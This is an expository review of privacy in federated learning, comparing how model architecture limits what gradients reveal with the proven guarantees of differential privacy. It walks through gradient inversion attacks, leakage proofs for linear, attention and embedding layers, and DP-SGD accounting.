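# Model Architecture as a Privacy Defence in Federated Learning, Compared with Differential Privacy

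## What federated learning shares and what counts as protection

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. The name dates from 2016, when a team at Google wanted to improve phone keyboards and photo apps without copying what people type and photograph into a data centre. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) describes a method in which each phone trains the shared model on its own data and sends back an update. An update is either a gradient, which lists how the model's error on that data would change with each of its weights, or the changed weights themselves. The phones are called "clients", and a central server coordinates them. Researchers have since proposed the same scheme for hospitals, insurers and manufacturers that want a joint model but cannot pool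 their records.

Clients compute their updates from private data, so an update can reveal some of that data. Differential privacy, the established remedy, uses random noise to provably limit how much one person's data can affect the result of training. The noise usually makes the model less accurate. Some researchers have found that attacks on updates fail even without the noise against certain model designs and under ordinary training conditions, and they suggest that these properties may be enough protection. Others answer that the failure of one attack is little evidence that the next one will fail.

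### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides each round into five steps. The server samples the available clients; a phone may qualify only when it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. Those clients download the current weights and a training program. Each one trains on its own data and computes an update. The server collects and combines the updates, then applies the result to the shared model. A typical phone application uses 50 to 5,000 devices per round and needs 500 to 10,000 rounds.

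How much training a client does before it reports depends on the protocol. In FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent), client $k$ computes a single gradient $g_k$, averaged over its $n_k$ examples, and the server takes one step:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the weights in round $t$, $\eta$ for the learning rate (the step size), $K$ for the number of clients and $n$ for the total number of examples they hold.

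In FedAvg (federated averaging), each client splits its $n_k$ examples into batches of $B$, updates the weights after each batch, and goes through all its data $E$ times. It then sends its final weights to the server, which averages the weights from all clients in proportion to $n_k$. Each client takes $E n_k / B$ local steps per round, so a client with 600 examples, batches of 50 and 20 passes takes 240. McMahan and colleagues designed FedAvg to save bandwidth, and any privacy benefit was a side effect. FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than the one-gradient protocol.

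FedAvg does have the side effect of giving the server less direct information about a client's data than FedSGD does. Under FedSGD, the server receives the exact gradient computed on the client's data at weights it knows. Under FedAvg, it can only subtract the old weights from the new ones, which gives the sum of many small updates. The client computes each update at slightly different weights, and the server never receives the weights in between.

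### Who sees what

In the basic protocol, whoever runs the server sees every client's update in every round. Other clients see only the shared model, which mixes the effects of everybody's data, and only in the rounds they join. Everyone else sees the finished model if the company deploys it.

The literature distinguishes two kinds of server. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) specifies that such a server may store and study each client's update separately, but may not change the model's architecture to suit the attack or send weights that do not come from genuine training. A malicious server can do both.

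Even honest-but-curious servers differ a good deal in what they know. In their survey *SoK*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) rank the assumptions that published attacks make, from level 0 to level 5. At level 0, the attacker has only the update, the model, and the size and number of the examples. Higher levels add general knowledge of what images look like, then knowledge of the client's kind of data, its training settings, and internal statistics from the model. Level 5 is malicious behaviour, which Du and colleagues think is unrealistic because clients could easily detect a doctored model. Avent and colleagues, however, list the malicious server among the adversaries a designer should consider.

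McMahan and colleagues gave an early argument for why updates are safer to share than data. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, an update cannot contain more information than the examples it was computed from. This is a weak limit, because an update that contained everything in the examples would still satisfy it. A footnote in their paper notes that if a model represents text only as a list of which words occur, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed.

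Avent and colleagues accordingly state that the basic protocol carries no formal guarantee of privacy, and *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), a design paper from Google, calls it "an incomplete privacy story" for two reasons. Individual updates can reveal private data unless the system adds them up without anyone seeing them individually, which a cryptographic technique called secure aggregation is designed to do. The sums can also encode individual data unless the training algorithm is differentially private. Google's newer system, described in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026), moves most of the computation from phones to isolated server hardware, so the basic protocol is no longer the only one in use.

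### Reconstructing data from a gradient

A gradient inversion attack tries to work backwards from the update to the examples. Suppose the server wants the photograph behind one gradient. It knows the weights, so it can compute the gradient that any given picture would have produced. It starts from random noise, computes the gradient of that noise, and measures how far this lies from the gradient the client sent. Then it changes the pixels slightly in whichever direction shrinks the gap, and repeats this, often thousands of times. In general form, the attacker looks for

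$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\; d\big(\nabla_w L_w(x, y),\; g^*\big) + \lambda R(x)$$

where $x$ is the current guess, $y$ its label, $w$ the weights the server sent out, and $L_w$ the training loss, which measures the model's error. $\nabla_w L_w(x,y)$ is the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and $g^*$ is the gradient the client actually sent. The function $d$ measures distance between two gradients. $R$ is a penalty on guesses that do not look like natural images, $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts, and $\hat{x}$ is the guess with the lowest total, which the attacker takes as the reconstruction.

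Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) introduced the idea in this form in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. They used the squared Euclidean distance for $d$, had no penalty term, and guessed the label together with the image. Adjusting the guess requires second derivatives because it means differentiating a gradient, so they replaced the usual ReLU activation, which sets negative numbers to zero and therefore has a kink, with a smooth sigmoid. They attacked models with random, untrained weights.

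Geiping and colleagues set out to attack realistic networks a year later and changed both terms. They argued that the length of a gradient mostly reflects how far training has got, while its direction carries the information about the image. Their distance is therefore one minus the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

$$d(a, b) = 1 - \frac{\langle a, b\rangle}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

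with $\langle a,b\rangle$ for the inner product and $\lVert a\rVert$ for the length of $a$. For $R$ they took total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth pictures over speckled ones. They treated the label as known, because an attacker can usually read it off the gradient of the last layer. Later attacks kept this core. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, observe that the objective has stayed essentially unchanged and that newer attacks differ mainly in what they assume the attacker knows.

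### The parts of a model that matter

Whether the search succeeds depends on the function that turns an image into a gradient, and therefore on the model's architecture. A linear (fully connected) layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and usually adds a constant, the bias, to each output. A skip connection carries the input of a block of layers around the block and adds it to the block's output. These blocks come in two versions. Pre-activation blocks normalise their input and apply a ReLU before the main computation, which leaves the skip path untouched. Post-activation blocks normalise and apply a ReLU after the main computation, then apply another ReLU after the addition.

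Normalisation rescales the values inside a network to keep a standard mean and spread. BatchNorm, the most common form for images, has two modes. In training mode, it uses the mean and variance of the current batch, so the result for one image depends on the other images in the batch or, in a batch of one, on the image's own statistics. In inference mode, it uses stored running averages, so it applies only a fixed scaling and shift. Training mode also updates those averages, by default to nine tenths of the old value plus one tenth of the new batch's. If the client sends the updated averages along with its gradient, the server, which broadcast the old ones, can calculate the batch's exact statistics, as Valadi and colleagues point out. LayerNorm, the form common in transformers, calculates its statistics separately for each example and works the same way in both modes.

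Image transformers begin with a patch embedding, which cuts the picture into small squares, often 16 pixels a side, and uses one linear map to turn each square into a vector, or token. The length of that vector inside the model is the hidden dimension. Attention then lets the tokens exchange information. Each token's new value is a weighted mixture of all the tokens, with weights computed from how well the tokens match one another.

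### Scoring a reconstruction

Researchers usually score an attack by comparing its output with the original image. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) starts from the mean squared error (MSE) between corresponding pixels. With pixel values between 0 and 1,

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

in decibels, so an MSE of 0.01 gives 20. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows and averages the results; identical images score 1. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a neural network and measures the distance between the features it extracts. Higher is closer for PSNR and SSIM, lower is closer for LPIPS. Du and colleagues, for example, treat an LPIPS above 0.1 as an unrecognisable reconstruction.

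A poor reconstruction score is not reliable evidence of privacy. *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* (Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues, 2023) compared such scores with human judgement. Five annotators per image judged whether they could still recognise what a reconstruction showed, and the paper ranked 14 models by how much each leaked, once by the human verdicts and once by each metric. On Kendall's rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation, SSIM reached only 0.29 against the human ranking and LPIPS 0.40. The best existing metric tested, which compares whole sets of images, reached 0.56. A model that looks safer on the usual scores may be the one whose reconstructions people recognise more often.

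Similarity scores can overstate or understate how much a reconstruction reveals. *Beyond Gradients* (2022) shows a reconstructed face that lacks the identifying features despite a PSNR of about 21 and a fairly high SSIM. Valadi and colleagues found that SSIM also rewards getting the overall colour right. In their experiments, small images with an SSIM of 0.054 kept recognisable content, while a larger image that scored 0.343 kept only faint traces of colour. They therefore also judged success by eye, which is sensible but hard to standardise.

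Average scores can also hide severe leaks of individual images. Geiping and colleagues found that the same attack recovered some images almost intact and almost nothing from others. These scores also don't measure leaks other than reconstructed images. Without reconstructing any image, an attacker may learn the labels, which can themselves be sensitive (a purchase history, for example), or whether a particular record was in the batch.

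### A failed attack and a proved bound

A structural defence is any architectural property or training condition that people rely on, without a proof, to limit leakage. The evidence for it is that known attacks fail. Valadi and colleagues, whose own results largely favour such defences, call a failed reconstruction "ambiguous". The gradient may not contain enough information to single out the image, because many different images would have produced nearly the same gradient, or the information may be there and the attack failed to find it. Only the first explanation would be lasting evidence for the defence, and a failed reconstruction alone doesn't show which is correct. In one of their tests, the attack returned a uniform image until they switched to more precise arithmetic. A faint but visible structure then appeared, so the model had been leaking information even when the attack seemed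 to fail.

Mistakes of this kind can favour the defences that look best. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) studies the related problem of rebuilding training images from a finished model. Simple changes to the attacks raised measured leakage by factors of 1.16 to 6.59, and the largest increases were among the defences with the strongest reported privacy.

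A randomised training procedure is differentially private if its output would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. The privacy budget, a pair of numbers written epsilon and delta, limits how much the likelihoods can differ, and smaller numbers mean stronger protection. This protection doesn't depend on the method of attack. If the output hardly depends on a person's data, no analysis of the output can reveal much about that data, whatever the analyst's skill or prior knowledge.

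Differential privacy protects against those who see only the noisy output. Avent and colleagues warn that a system can offer strong privacy against the analysts who use a model and none against the server that trained it. A large epsilon also permits a lot of leakage, even when the guarantee is proven. A differentially private system with a large epsilon, or with noise added in the wrong place, may therefore leak more in practice than a well-chosen architecture without any noise. Whether it does has to be tested empirically.

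A structural defence can fail later, however. McMahan and colleagues wrote that updates should be ephemeral, but a curious server can keep them, and an update that resists every attack known today may not resist a better one published later. A proved bound also covers future attacks, while a structural defence has to be tested against each new one after the client has already sent the update.

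## What a model's structure lets a gradient reveal: proofs and their limits

For some parts of a network, it is possible to prove algebraically whether a gradient determines the data, which a failed attack cannot establish. These proofs hold only under stated conditions, and far more of them show that something leaks than that something stays hidden.

### Linear layers

In a linear layer, neuron $i$ computes $z_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$ from the input $x$, its weights $w_i$ and its bias $b_i$. Write $s_i$ for the neuron's error signal, the rate at which the loss $L$ changes with $z_i$. By the chain rule,

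$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = s_i\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = s_i$$

The weight gradient is the input multiplied by a single number, the error signal, and the bias gradient is the error signal itself. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient therefore gives the input. Suppose the input is (3, 1, 2) and the error signal is 0.5. The client sends a weight gradient of (1.5, 0.5, 1.0) and a bias gradient of 0.5, and the server divides to recover (3, 1, 2) without searching or guessing what the data looks like.

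Geiping and colleagues proved that a server can recover the input to any fully connected layer in this way, whatever the rest of the network looks like, as long as at least one neuron has a non-zero error signal. Removing the bias would hide little, because the weight gradient would still be proportional to the input. From this layer alone, a server could still recover everything about the input except its overall scale, which in a photograph is roughly the brightness.

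The input to a layer is the client's data only if the layer comes first or follows only other fully connected layers. Most image models instead begin with a convolution or a patch embedding, which applies the same weights at many places in the image. A 224 by 224 image cut into 16-pixel squares has 196 patches, so even for a single image the gradient of the patch embedding is a sum of 196 terms, and the division returns a blend of patches. Most classifiers end with a linear layer, though, where the division recovers the features that the earlier layers extracted from the image.

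Batches cause the same kind of blending. If the batch also contains a second input, (0, 4, 4), with an error signal of -0.25, that input's weight gradient is (0, -1, -1). The weight gradients then sum to (1.5, -0.5, 0) and the error signals to 0.25. Dividing the weight total by the error total gives (6, -2, 0), which is twice the first input minus the second, and the server doesn't know those proportions.

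The ReLU activation often undoes the blending, because a neuron with a negative sum has an error signal of zero. If the second input gives this neuron a negative sum, that input adds nothing to either gradient. The totals are then (1.5, 0.5, 1.0) and 0.5, and their ratio is again exactly (3, 1, 2). In a layer with 1,000 neurons, there are 1,000 chances for a neuron to be active for only one example in the batch.

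Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021), in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, measured how much training data an honest-but-curious server can recover from gradients without manipulating the model. They used randomly initialised networks whose first layer was fully connected, with 1,000 neurons. With batches of 100, the server recovered 20 to 26% of the images in two collections of photographs without any error, and 4 to 6% of handwritten digits. For film reviews, it recovered 90% of a batch of 20, 55% of a batch of 50, 25% of a batch of 100 and 13% of a batch of 200. These percentages come to about 18, 28, 25 and 26 reviews, so beyond the smallest batch the number of reviews exposed barely changed, although the falling percentages make large batches look protective.

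Running several local steps does not necessarily prevent the leak either. An example's input to the first layer stays the same while the weights change, so at every step a neuron's weight gradient is that input times its bias gradient. The sums over many steps therefore have the same ratio, provided the neuron stays active for only that one example. *Fidel* (2021), a paper on the same kind of leak, found single-example neurons fairly common in batches of 10, including in the first fully connected layer after a stack of convolutions. It also points out that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, makes them more likely because it sets more error signals to zero.

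An attacker can sometimes separate the inputs even when every neuron mixes several of them. Stack the batch into a matrix $X$ with one row per example, and the error signals into a matrix $S$ with one row per neuron and one column per example. The weight gradient is then

$$G = S X$$

and its rank, the number of independent directions it contains, is at most the batch size. Standard linear algebra splits $G$ into two factors of the right shapes, $G = L R$, but infinitely many splits exist, since $(LQ)(Q^{-1}R)$ gives the same product for any invertible matrix $Q$. *SPEAR* (Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues, 2024) finds the true one by using the zeros that ReLU leaves in $S$. It samples candidates for $Q$ and scores each by whether the zeros in the resulting error signals fall where the reconstructed inputs would have switched the neurons off. The method recovers whole batches exactly with high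 probability, so a gradient that looks hopelessly mixed to the division trick can still determine every input.

### Attention layers and the hidden dimension

An attention layer starts with linear maps too. Let $Z$ be the matrix that enters the layer, with one row for each of the $T$ tokens in the batch and $h$ columns, where $h$ is the hidden dimension. The layer multiplies $Z$ by a weight matrix $W_Q$ to get the "queries" $Q$, which it uses to work out how well tokens match. The gradient again factors into inputs and error signals:

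$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_Q} = Z^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial Q}$$

Every column of this gradient is a weighted sum of token vectors. If the batch has fewer tokens than the hidden dimension $h$, the columns span only a lower-dimensional subspace of the $h$-dimensional space. When the error signals have full rank, this subspace is exactly the span of the batch's token vectors, so it contains the vector of every token the client used. A randomly chosen vector almost surely lies outside it.

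*DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) uses this to attack language models. The attacker knows the vocabulary, which is about 50,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-2. For each token at each position, the attacker computes the vector that would enter the first attention layer, measures its distance from the span of the gradient, and keeps the token if that distance is close to zero.

That gives a set of tokens without their order. To order them, the attack repeats the test at the second attention layer. In a decoder, the type of model that generates text, the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. The attacker can therefore take a correct beginning of a sentence, try each surviving token as the next one, and keep the extensions whose vectors lie in the span of that layer's gradient.

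The proof that wrong tokens fail the test assumes random vectors, but real token embeddings are not random, and in practice some wrong tokens pass. On a GPT-2 batch of 32 sentences with 391 tokens in total, the first test cut the candidates for the opening word from about 50,000 to just under 300, of which only 32 were correct. The second layer's test left exactly those 32.

Encoders, which read a whole sentence at once, resist the attack better. Each vector depends on every token in the sentence, so the attacker cannot build sentences one word at a time and has to try whole combinations. On BERT, an encoder, *DAGER* recovered single sentences perfectly but only 37% of the words in batches of eight film reviews. Encoders resist better because the search takes more computation, and the same information may well be in the gradient.

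The rank of the gradient limits the token test. $W_Q$ has $h$ rows, so its gradient has rank at most $h$. Once the batch contains $h$ tokens with independent vectors, their span fills the whole space and every word in the vocabulary passes the test. GPT-2 has a hidden dimension $h$ of 768. Twelve sentences of 64 tokens contain that many tokens, and sixteen contain 1,024. *DAGER* compares GPT-2 with Meta's LLaMa-2 7B on batches of film reviews, scoring the overlap between the recovered words and the true ones, where 100 is perfect.

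| Model | Hidden dimension | 16 reviews | 32 reviews | 64 reviews | 128 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| LLaMa-2 7B | 4,096 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

This limit explains the collapse between 32 and 64 reviews. It also makes larger language models easier to attack in this way, because a wider model leaves room for more tokens before the span fills up. Choosing a small hidden dimension as a structural defence would reduce the model's capacity.

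Fine-tuning with LoRA (low-rank adaptation) lowers the limit. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices instead, with an inner width $r$ that is usually far below $h$. The same algebra applies to one of these matrices, but only if the batch contains fewer than $r$ tokens. With $r$ at 256, a common setting for LLaMa-2, the limit falls from 4,096 tokens to 256. On small batches below that limit, *DAGER* still recovered about 95% of the text.

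A batch above the limit is not necessarily private. The limit applies to one test on one matrix, and the rest of the gradient contains more information. An attack in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) recovers exact sentences from gradient sums that cover several times more tokens than the hidden dimension.

The token test is also sensitive to noise, because a little random noise on the gradient pushes the true token vectors slightly out of the measured span, and a strict yes-or-no test then rejects them. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, found that *DAGER* recovers almost nothing under noise of the kind that differential privacy adds. Their own attack replaces the yes-or-no test with a quantity to minimise, gradually moving arbitrary vectors closer to the span, so a small displacement does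 less damage. It still recovered more than 70% of the words at noise levels up to 0.001, where the older test had failed. This shows that the earlier failure came from the test and not from missing information. It does not contradict any privacy guarantee, because a noise level alone does not determine a privacy budget.

### The embedding table

A language model turns each token into a vector by looking it up in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. Training on a sentence uses only the rows of the tokens in it. For token $v$, with $t_i$ for the token at position $i$ and $e_i$ for its vector, the gradient of the row is

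$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial E_v} = \sum_{i\,:\,t_i = v} \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i}$$

If the client never used a token as an input, that token's row in the embedding gradient is a sum with no terms, so it is zero. A server can therefore list the words in the client's text by looking for non-zero rows, whatever the batch size or hidden dimension. The list lacks word order, but a rare surname or the name of a disease may be sensitive on its own.

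The final layer of a language model also needs a table with one row per token, to convert its last hidden vector into a score for every possible next word. Some models, such as Pythia, keep this output table separate. Others, including GPT-2, Gemma and Llama-3.2-1B, use one table for both jobs, which saves memory. The gradient of an output row is

$$\big(p_v - \mathbf{1}[v = \text{next token}]\big)\,u$$

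where $u$ is the last hidden vector, $p_v$ is the probability that the model assigned to token $v$, and the bracketed indicator is 1 for the correct next token and 0 otherwise. The model assigns every token some probability, so almost every output row has a non-zero gradient. In a shared table, these values cover up the zeros that would have given the input words away.

Sharing one embedding table between input and output makes the leak less precise but does not stop it. Shrikanth and colleagues tested both designs on a sum of gradients from 128 short texts. On Pythia, which has separate tables, they identified 866 of the 921 distinct tokens with no false identifications. Tokens that appear only at the end of a sentence are never inputs, which may explain some of the missing tokens. On GPT-2, which shares the table, they took the 4,096 rows with the largest gradients and worked out which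 of them behaved like inputs. This found 875 of 906 tokens, but only about a fifth of the tokens on the resulting list were correct. An attack that then checks whole sentences can still use this list, but it needs more computation.

### Skip connections

Du and colleagues give an algebraic argument that skip connections help attackers. Take a block that multiplies its input $I$ by a matrix $W$ to produce an output $O$, and leave out the activation for simplicity. During training, the error signal travels backwards through the block:

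$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial I} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial O}\,W$$

With a skip connection, $O = WI + I$, and differentiating again gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial I} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial O}\,(W + \mathbf{1}) = \frac{\partial L}{\partial O}\,W + \frac{\partial L}{\partial O}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the identity matrix. The extra term is the error signal itself, which passes the block unchanged. Over several blocks these terms multiply. Three plain blocks give one product of three matrices, while three blocks with skip connections give eight products, one for each way of going through or around each block. If every $W$ were simply the number 0.1, the signal would shrink to 0.001 of its size in the plain network and grow to 1.331 times its size in the other. The first layer's weight gradient is this signal times the layer's input, so a skip connection makes the input's contribution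 to the gradient much larger.

A smaller gradient does not necessarily carry less information, however. A server with precise arithmetic could multiply the weaker gradient by 1,000, and the cosine distance that Geiping and colleagues introduced ignores length. A block destroys information only where it maps different signals to the same one. Suppose $W$ scales the first component of a signal by 0.1 and deletes the second. A plain network then turns the signal (1, 1) into (0.1, 0), and the second component cannot be recovered. A skip connection adds the original signal back, which gives (1.1, 1) and preserves both components. Real blocks routinely delete components because ReLU zeroes them.

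That is a better reason than the number of paths to think that skip connections leak, and it also suggests that the type of block matters. In a pre-activation block the extra term passes through unchanged, while the final ReLU of a post-activation block can still set parts of it to zero. But the derivation treats each block as a single matrix and doesn't address how many different images would produce the same gradient. It makes the effect plausible, but the evidence comes from experiments, in which attacks by Du and colleagues worked less well when they cut the connections.

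### Fewer equations than unknowns

Du and colleagues also give an apparent proof of privacy. A gradient has one number for each of the model's $p$ parameters, while a batch of $B$ examples with $D$ values each has $B \times D$ unknowns. According to their theorem, if $p < B \times D$, at least one other batch gives exactly the same gradient, so an attacker who matched the gradient perfectly could still recover the wrong data.

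The condition is hard to meet. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has about 11.7 million parameters. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so it takes 78 images for the unknowns to outnumber the parameters. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, it takes about 3,800. Du and colleagues' own attacks already had difficulty with small images at batches of around 30. The theorem can't explain those failures, because at that batch size the server has over a hundred times as many equations as unknowns.

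The proof is also weaker than the statement. It replaces the gradient function with its linear approximation near the true data. A linear map from many dimensions to fewer always sends some direction to zero, so a small step in that direction leaves the gradient *nearly* unchanged. The proof also assumes that this step is a multiple of the data itself, which the linear algebra does not guarantee.

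The statement can fail at particular points. For example, $f(a, b) = a^2 + b^2$ turns two numbers into one. If the output is 25, the input could be anywhere on a circle, but if the output is 0, the input must be (0, 0), even though there are fewer equations than unknowns. For smooth functions, standard results in calculus guarantee other inputs with the same output near typical points, so the conclusion is probably right for most real batches.

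Even then, having alternatives does not hide the data. The proof concerns an alternative very close to the original, and a picture that differs imperceptibly from the client's photograph reveals everything the photograph does. The alternative also need not look like an image, so an attacker may be able to rule it out. In the circle example, an attacker who knows that $a$ and $b$ are positive whole numbers and that $a$ is the smaller can conclude from the output 25 that they are 3 and 4. Knowledge about photographs helps in the same way, though less precisely. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, objects have outlines and faces have eyes, and almost all the pixel arrays that match a gradient break these rules.

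Geiping and colleagues compare the case of too few parameters to recovering an image from incomplete measurements, which engineers often do by assuming that the image has structure. Text is even more constrained because each token is one of about 50,000 possibilities. An alternative with slightly different numbers is therefore a valid candidate only if those numbers also represent a sentence.

Du and colleagues also report results that suggest parameter counts are a poor guide to leakage. They attacked GoogLeNet, an image classifier, using only the gradient of its first multi-branch block, which holds 2.27% of the parameters. The reconstruction was better than with the full gradient (an LPIPS of 0.088 against 0.205, where lower is closer to the original). Part of a gradient cannot contain more information about the data than the whole, so the full-gradient attack had failed to use information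 available to it, which a count of equations does not account for.

To establish privacy, a counting argument must show that the batches that produce the same gradient include realistic ones that differ from the true batch in the details that matter. The theorem doesn't prove this, and proving it for photographs would require a mathematical description of realistic photographs.

### Error bounds for simple networks

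A more careful theory bounds how large the attacker's error must be. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses*, study networks with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons and random weights. They use an attack that does not search for a matching gradient. It combines the gradients of the neurons into an array which, because the weights are random, approximates a weighted sum of the products of each input with itself. An ordinary sum of inputs has many possible splits, but the attacker can decompose this sum into the individual inputs. With $B$ examples of $D$ values each, the error of the attack is, with high probability, at most of the order of

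$$B\,\sqrt{\frac{D}{m}}$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Four times as many neurons halve this bound, and a batch eight times larger needs 64 times as many neurons to keep it the same. Wider networks are therefore easier to invert, which agrees with what *DAGER* found for the hidden dimension by a quite different method.

Liu and colleagues also derive a lower bound, which applies to every attack and not only theirs. If the gradient contains random noise of size $\sigma$, no method can guarantee an error below the order of

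$$\sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{D}{m}}$$

Without noise, $\sigma$ is zero and so is the bound. The theory then guarantees no protection at all, however the network is shaped.

The same analysis covers several training conditions that people count as structural defences. Taking two local steps instead of one leaves both bounds unchanged, and clipping the gradient to a fixed length leaves the attack's bound unchanged. Dropout acts like a narrower network, so switching off half the neurons raises both bounds by a factor of about 1.4, a much smaller effect than people often assume. Pruning, which sets the smallest gradient entries to zero, breaks an assumption behind the attack, and the paper has no upper bound for it. Pruning may protect data, or a better attack may simply be missing. All of these results concern shallow networks with random weights, and trained networks with dozens of layers may behave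 differently.

Liu and colleagues do give one example of a structure that hides individual inputs. They point out that in a purely linear network with a squared-error loss, the gradient reveals only the sum of the inputs. For the two inputs used above, the server would learn (3, 5, 6), and countless pairs add up to that. Adding parameters would not help the server, so here the architecture does limit what the gradient contains. Liu and colleagues use the example to argue that differential privacy is stricter than preventing reconstruction requires, since the sum is not differentially private and yet nobody can recover the individual inputs from it.

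The argument depends on the attacker having no particular prior knowledge, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. A server that already has the second record, (0, 4, 4), can subtract it from the sum to recover the first. A hospital's insurer might well have the records of every patient in a batch except one.

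## What differential privacy proves

Differential privacy assumes an attacker, such as an insurer, who knows every record in a batch except one. A limit on what this attacker can learn also applies to anyone who knows less.

Take two training sets, $d$ and $d'$, that are identical except that only one of them contains a particular record. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, call a randomised procedure $M$ $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

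$$\Pr[M(d) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d') \in S] + \delta$$

Either set can be $d$, so the limit applies in both directions. If epsilon and delta are both zero, the output has the same distribution with or without the record and reveals nothing about it. If delta is zero, one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 2.7 at an epsilon of 1, and at most 2,981 at an epsilon of 8.

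Delta allows for outcomes that break this limit. A procedure that did nothing except publish each record in full with probability delta would satisfy the definition with an epsilon of zero. With a million records and a delta of 0.00001, it would expose about ten records. Abadi and colleagues therefore want delta to be smaller than one divided by the number of records.

### DP-SGD step by step

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) is the usual way to train a neural network under this definition. In Abadi and colleagues' version, each round has five steps.

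1. Sample: pick each of the $N$ training examples independently with probability $q$.
2. Clip: compute a separate gradient for each chosen example, and if it is longer than a threshold $C$, shrink it to length $C$.
3. Add up the clipped gradients.
4. Add noise: draw a random number from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma C$ for every weight, and add it to the sum.
5. Divide by the expected batch size $qN$ and update the weights.

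In one line, with $B_t$ for the examples in round $t$ and $g_i$ for the gradient of example $i$,

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{qN}\left(\sum_{i \in B_t} g_i \min\!\Big(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\Big) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

With a clipping threshold of 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays the same. Ordinary training often clips too, but usually clips the batch average, which would not be enough here because a single extreme example could still dominate the average.

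Each round reveals a little more, so a privacy accountant has to track the total over the whole of training. Sampling helps, because a given example contributes nothing in most rounds. The total grows roughly as

$$\varepsilon \;\propto\; \frac{q\sqrt{T \log(1/\delta)}}{\sigma}$$

for $T$ rounds, so four times as many rounds double epsilon unless the noise doubles as well. Abadi and colleagues also found a tighter way to count. They took a run with a 1% sample per round, a $\sigma$ of 4, a delta of 0.00001 and 10,000 rounds, which is about 100 passes through the data. The best earlier theorem gave an epsilon of 9.34 and theirs gave 1.26. Both numbers describe the same run with the same noise and the same leakage. Epsilon is only an upper limit, and a better proof can lower it without any change to the system.

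### Why the architecture plays no part

The proof needs one fact about the gradients, which is that none is longer than $C$ after clipping. Adding or removing an example then moves the sum by at most $C$. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so only the direction of that shift can tell an attacker whether the example was there. The noise in all the other directions looks the same either way. However many weights the model has, the problem shrinks to telling apart two distributions of a single number. In units of $C$, these are

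$$(1-q)\,\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2) + q\,\mathcal{N}(1,\sigma^2) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

This comparison does not depend on the model's depth, skip connections, hidden dimension or stage of training, or on the weights that the server sends out. A doctored model might produce a gradient that contains an exact copy of a photograph, but clipping would limit the gradient's length to $C$ and the noise would obscure the copy. This holds only if the server has no access to the clipping and noising steps.

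The guarantee also survives any later processing. If someone applies a function $f$ to the output, the event that $f(M(d))$ falls in some set is the same as the event that $M(d)$ falls in the set of outputs that $f$ maps there, and the definition already covers every set of outputs. Any attack, including one that nobody has invented yet, is such a function, and so is the step from the noisy gradients to the finished model. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) explain in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* that the standard analysis assumes the attacker sees the noisy gradient of every round, and that the finished model inherits the guarantee.

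### Records, users and rounds

Differential privacy protects whatever unit the two training sets differ by. If that unit is one photograph, a person with many photographs in the data gets much less protection than the stated epsilon suggests. When delta is zero, the epsilons add up, so someone with eight photographs and an epsilon of 1 per photograph has a personal epsilon of 8.

DP-FedAvg, a private version of federated averaging, protects each user's data as a whole. Each client trains locally as usual, and the system clips the client's whole update instead of the gradient of each example. It then adds noise to the sum of the clipped updates. Clipping limits each client's influence, however many records or local steps went into its update. According to *Improving Deep Learning with Differential Privacy using Gradient Encoding and Denoising* (2020), McMahan and colleagues showed that this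 kind of training could give user-level guarantees with an acceptable loss of accuracy. In a group of hospitals, though, it would protect each hospital's whole contribution, which requires a lot of noise when there are only a few hospitals. Protecting each patient would require DP-SGD inside each hospital.

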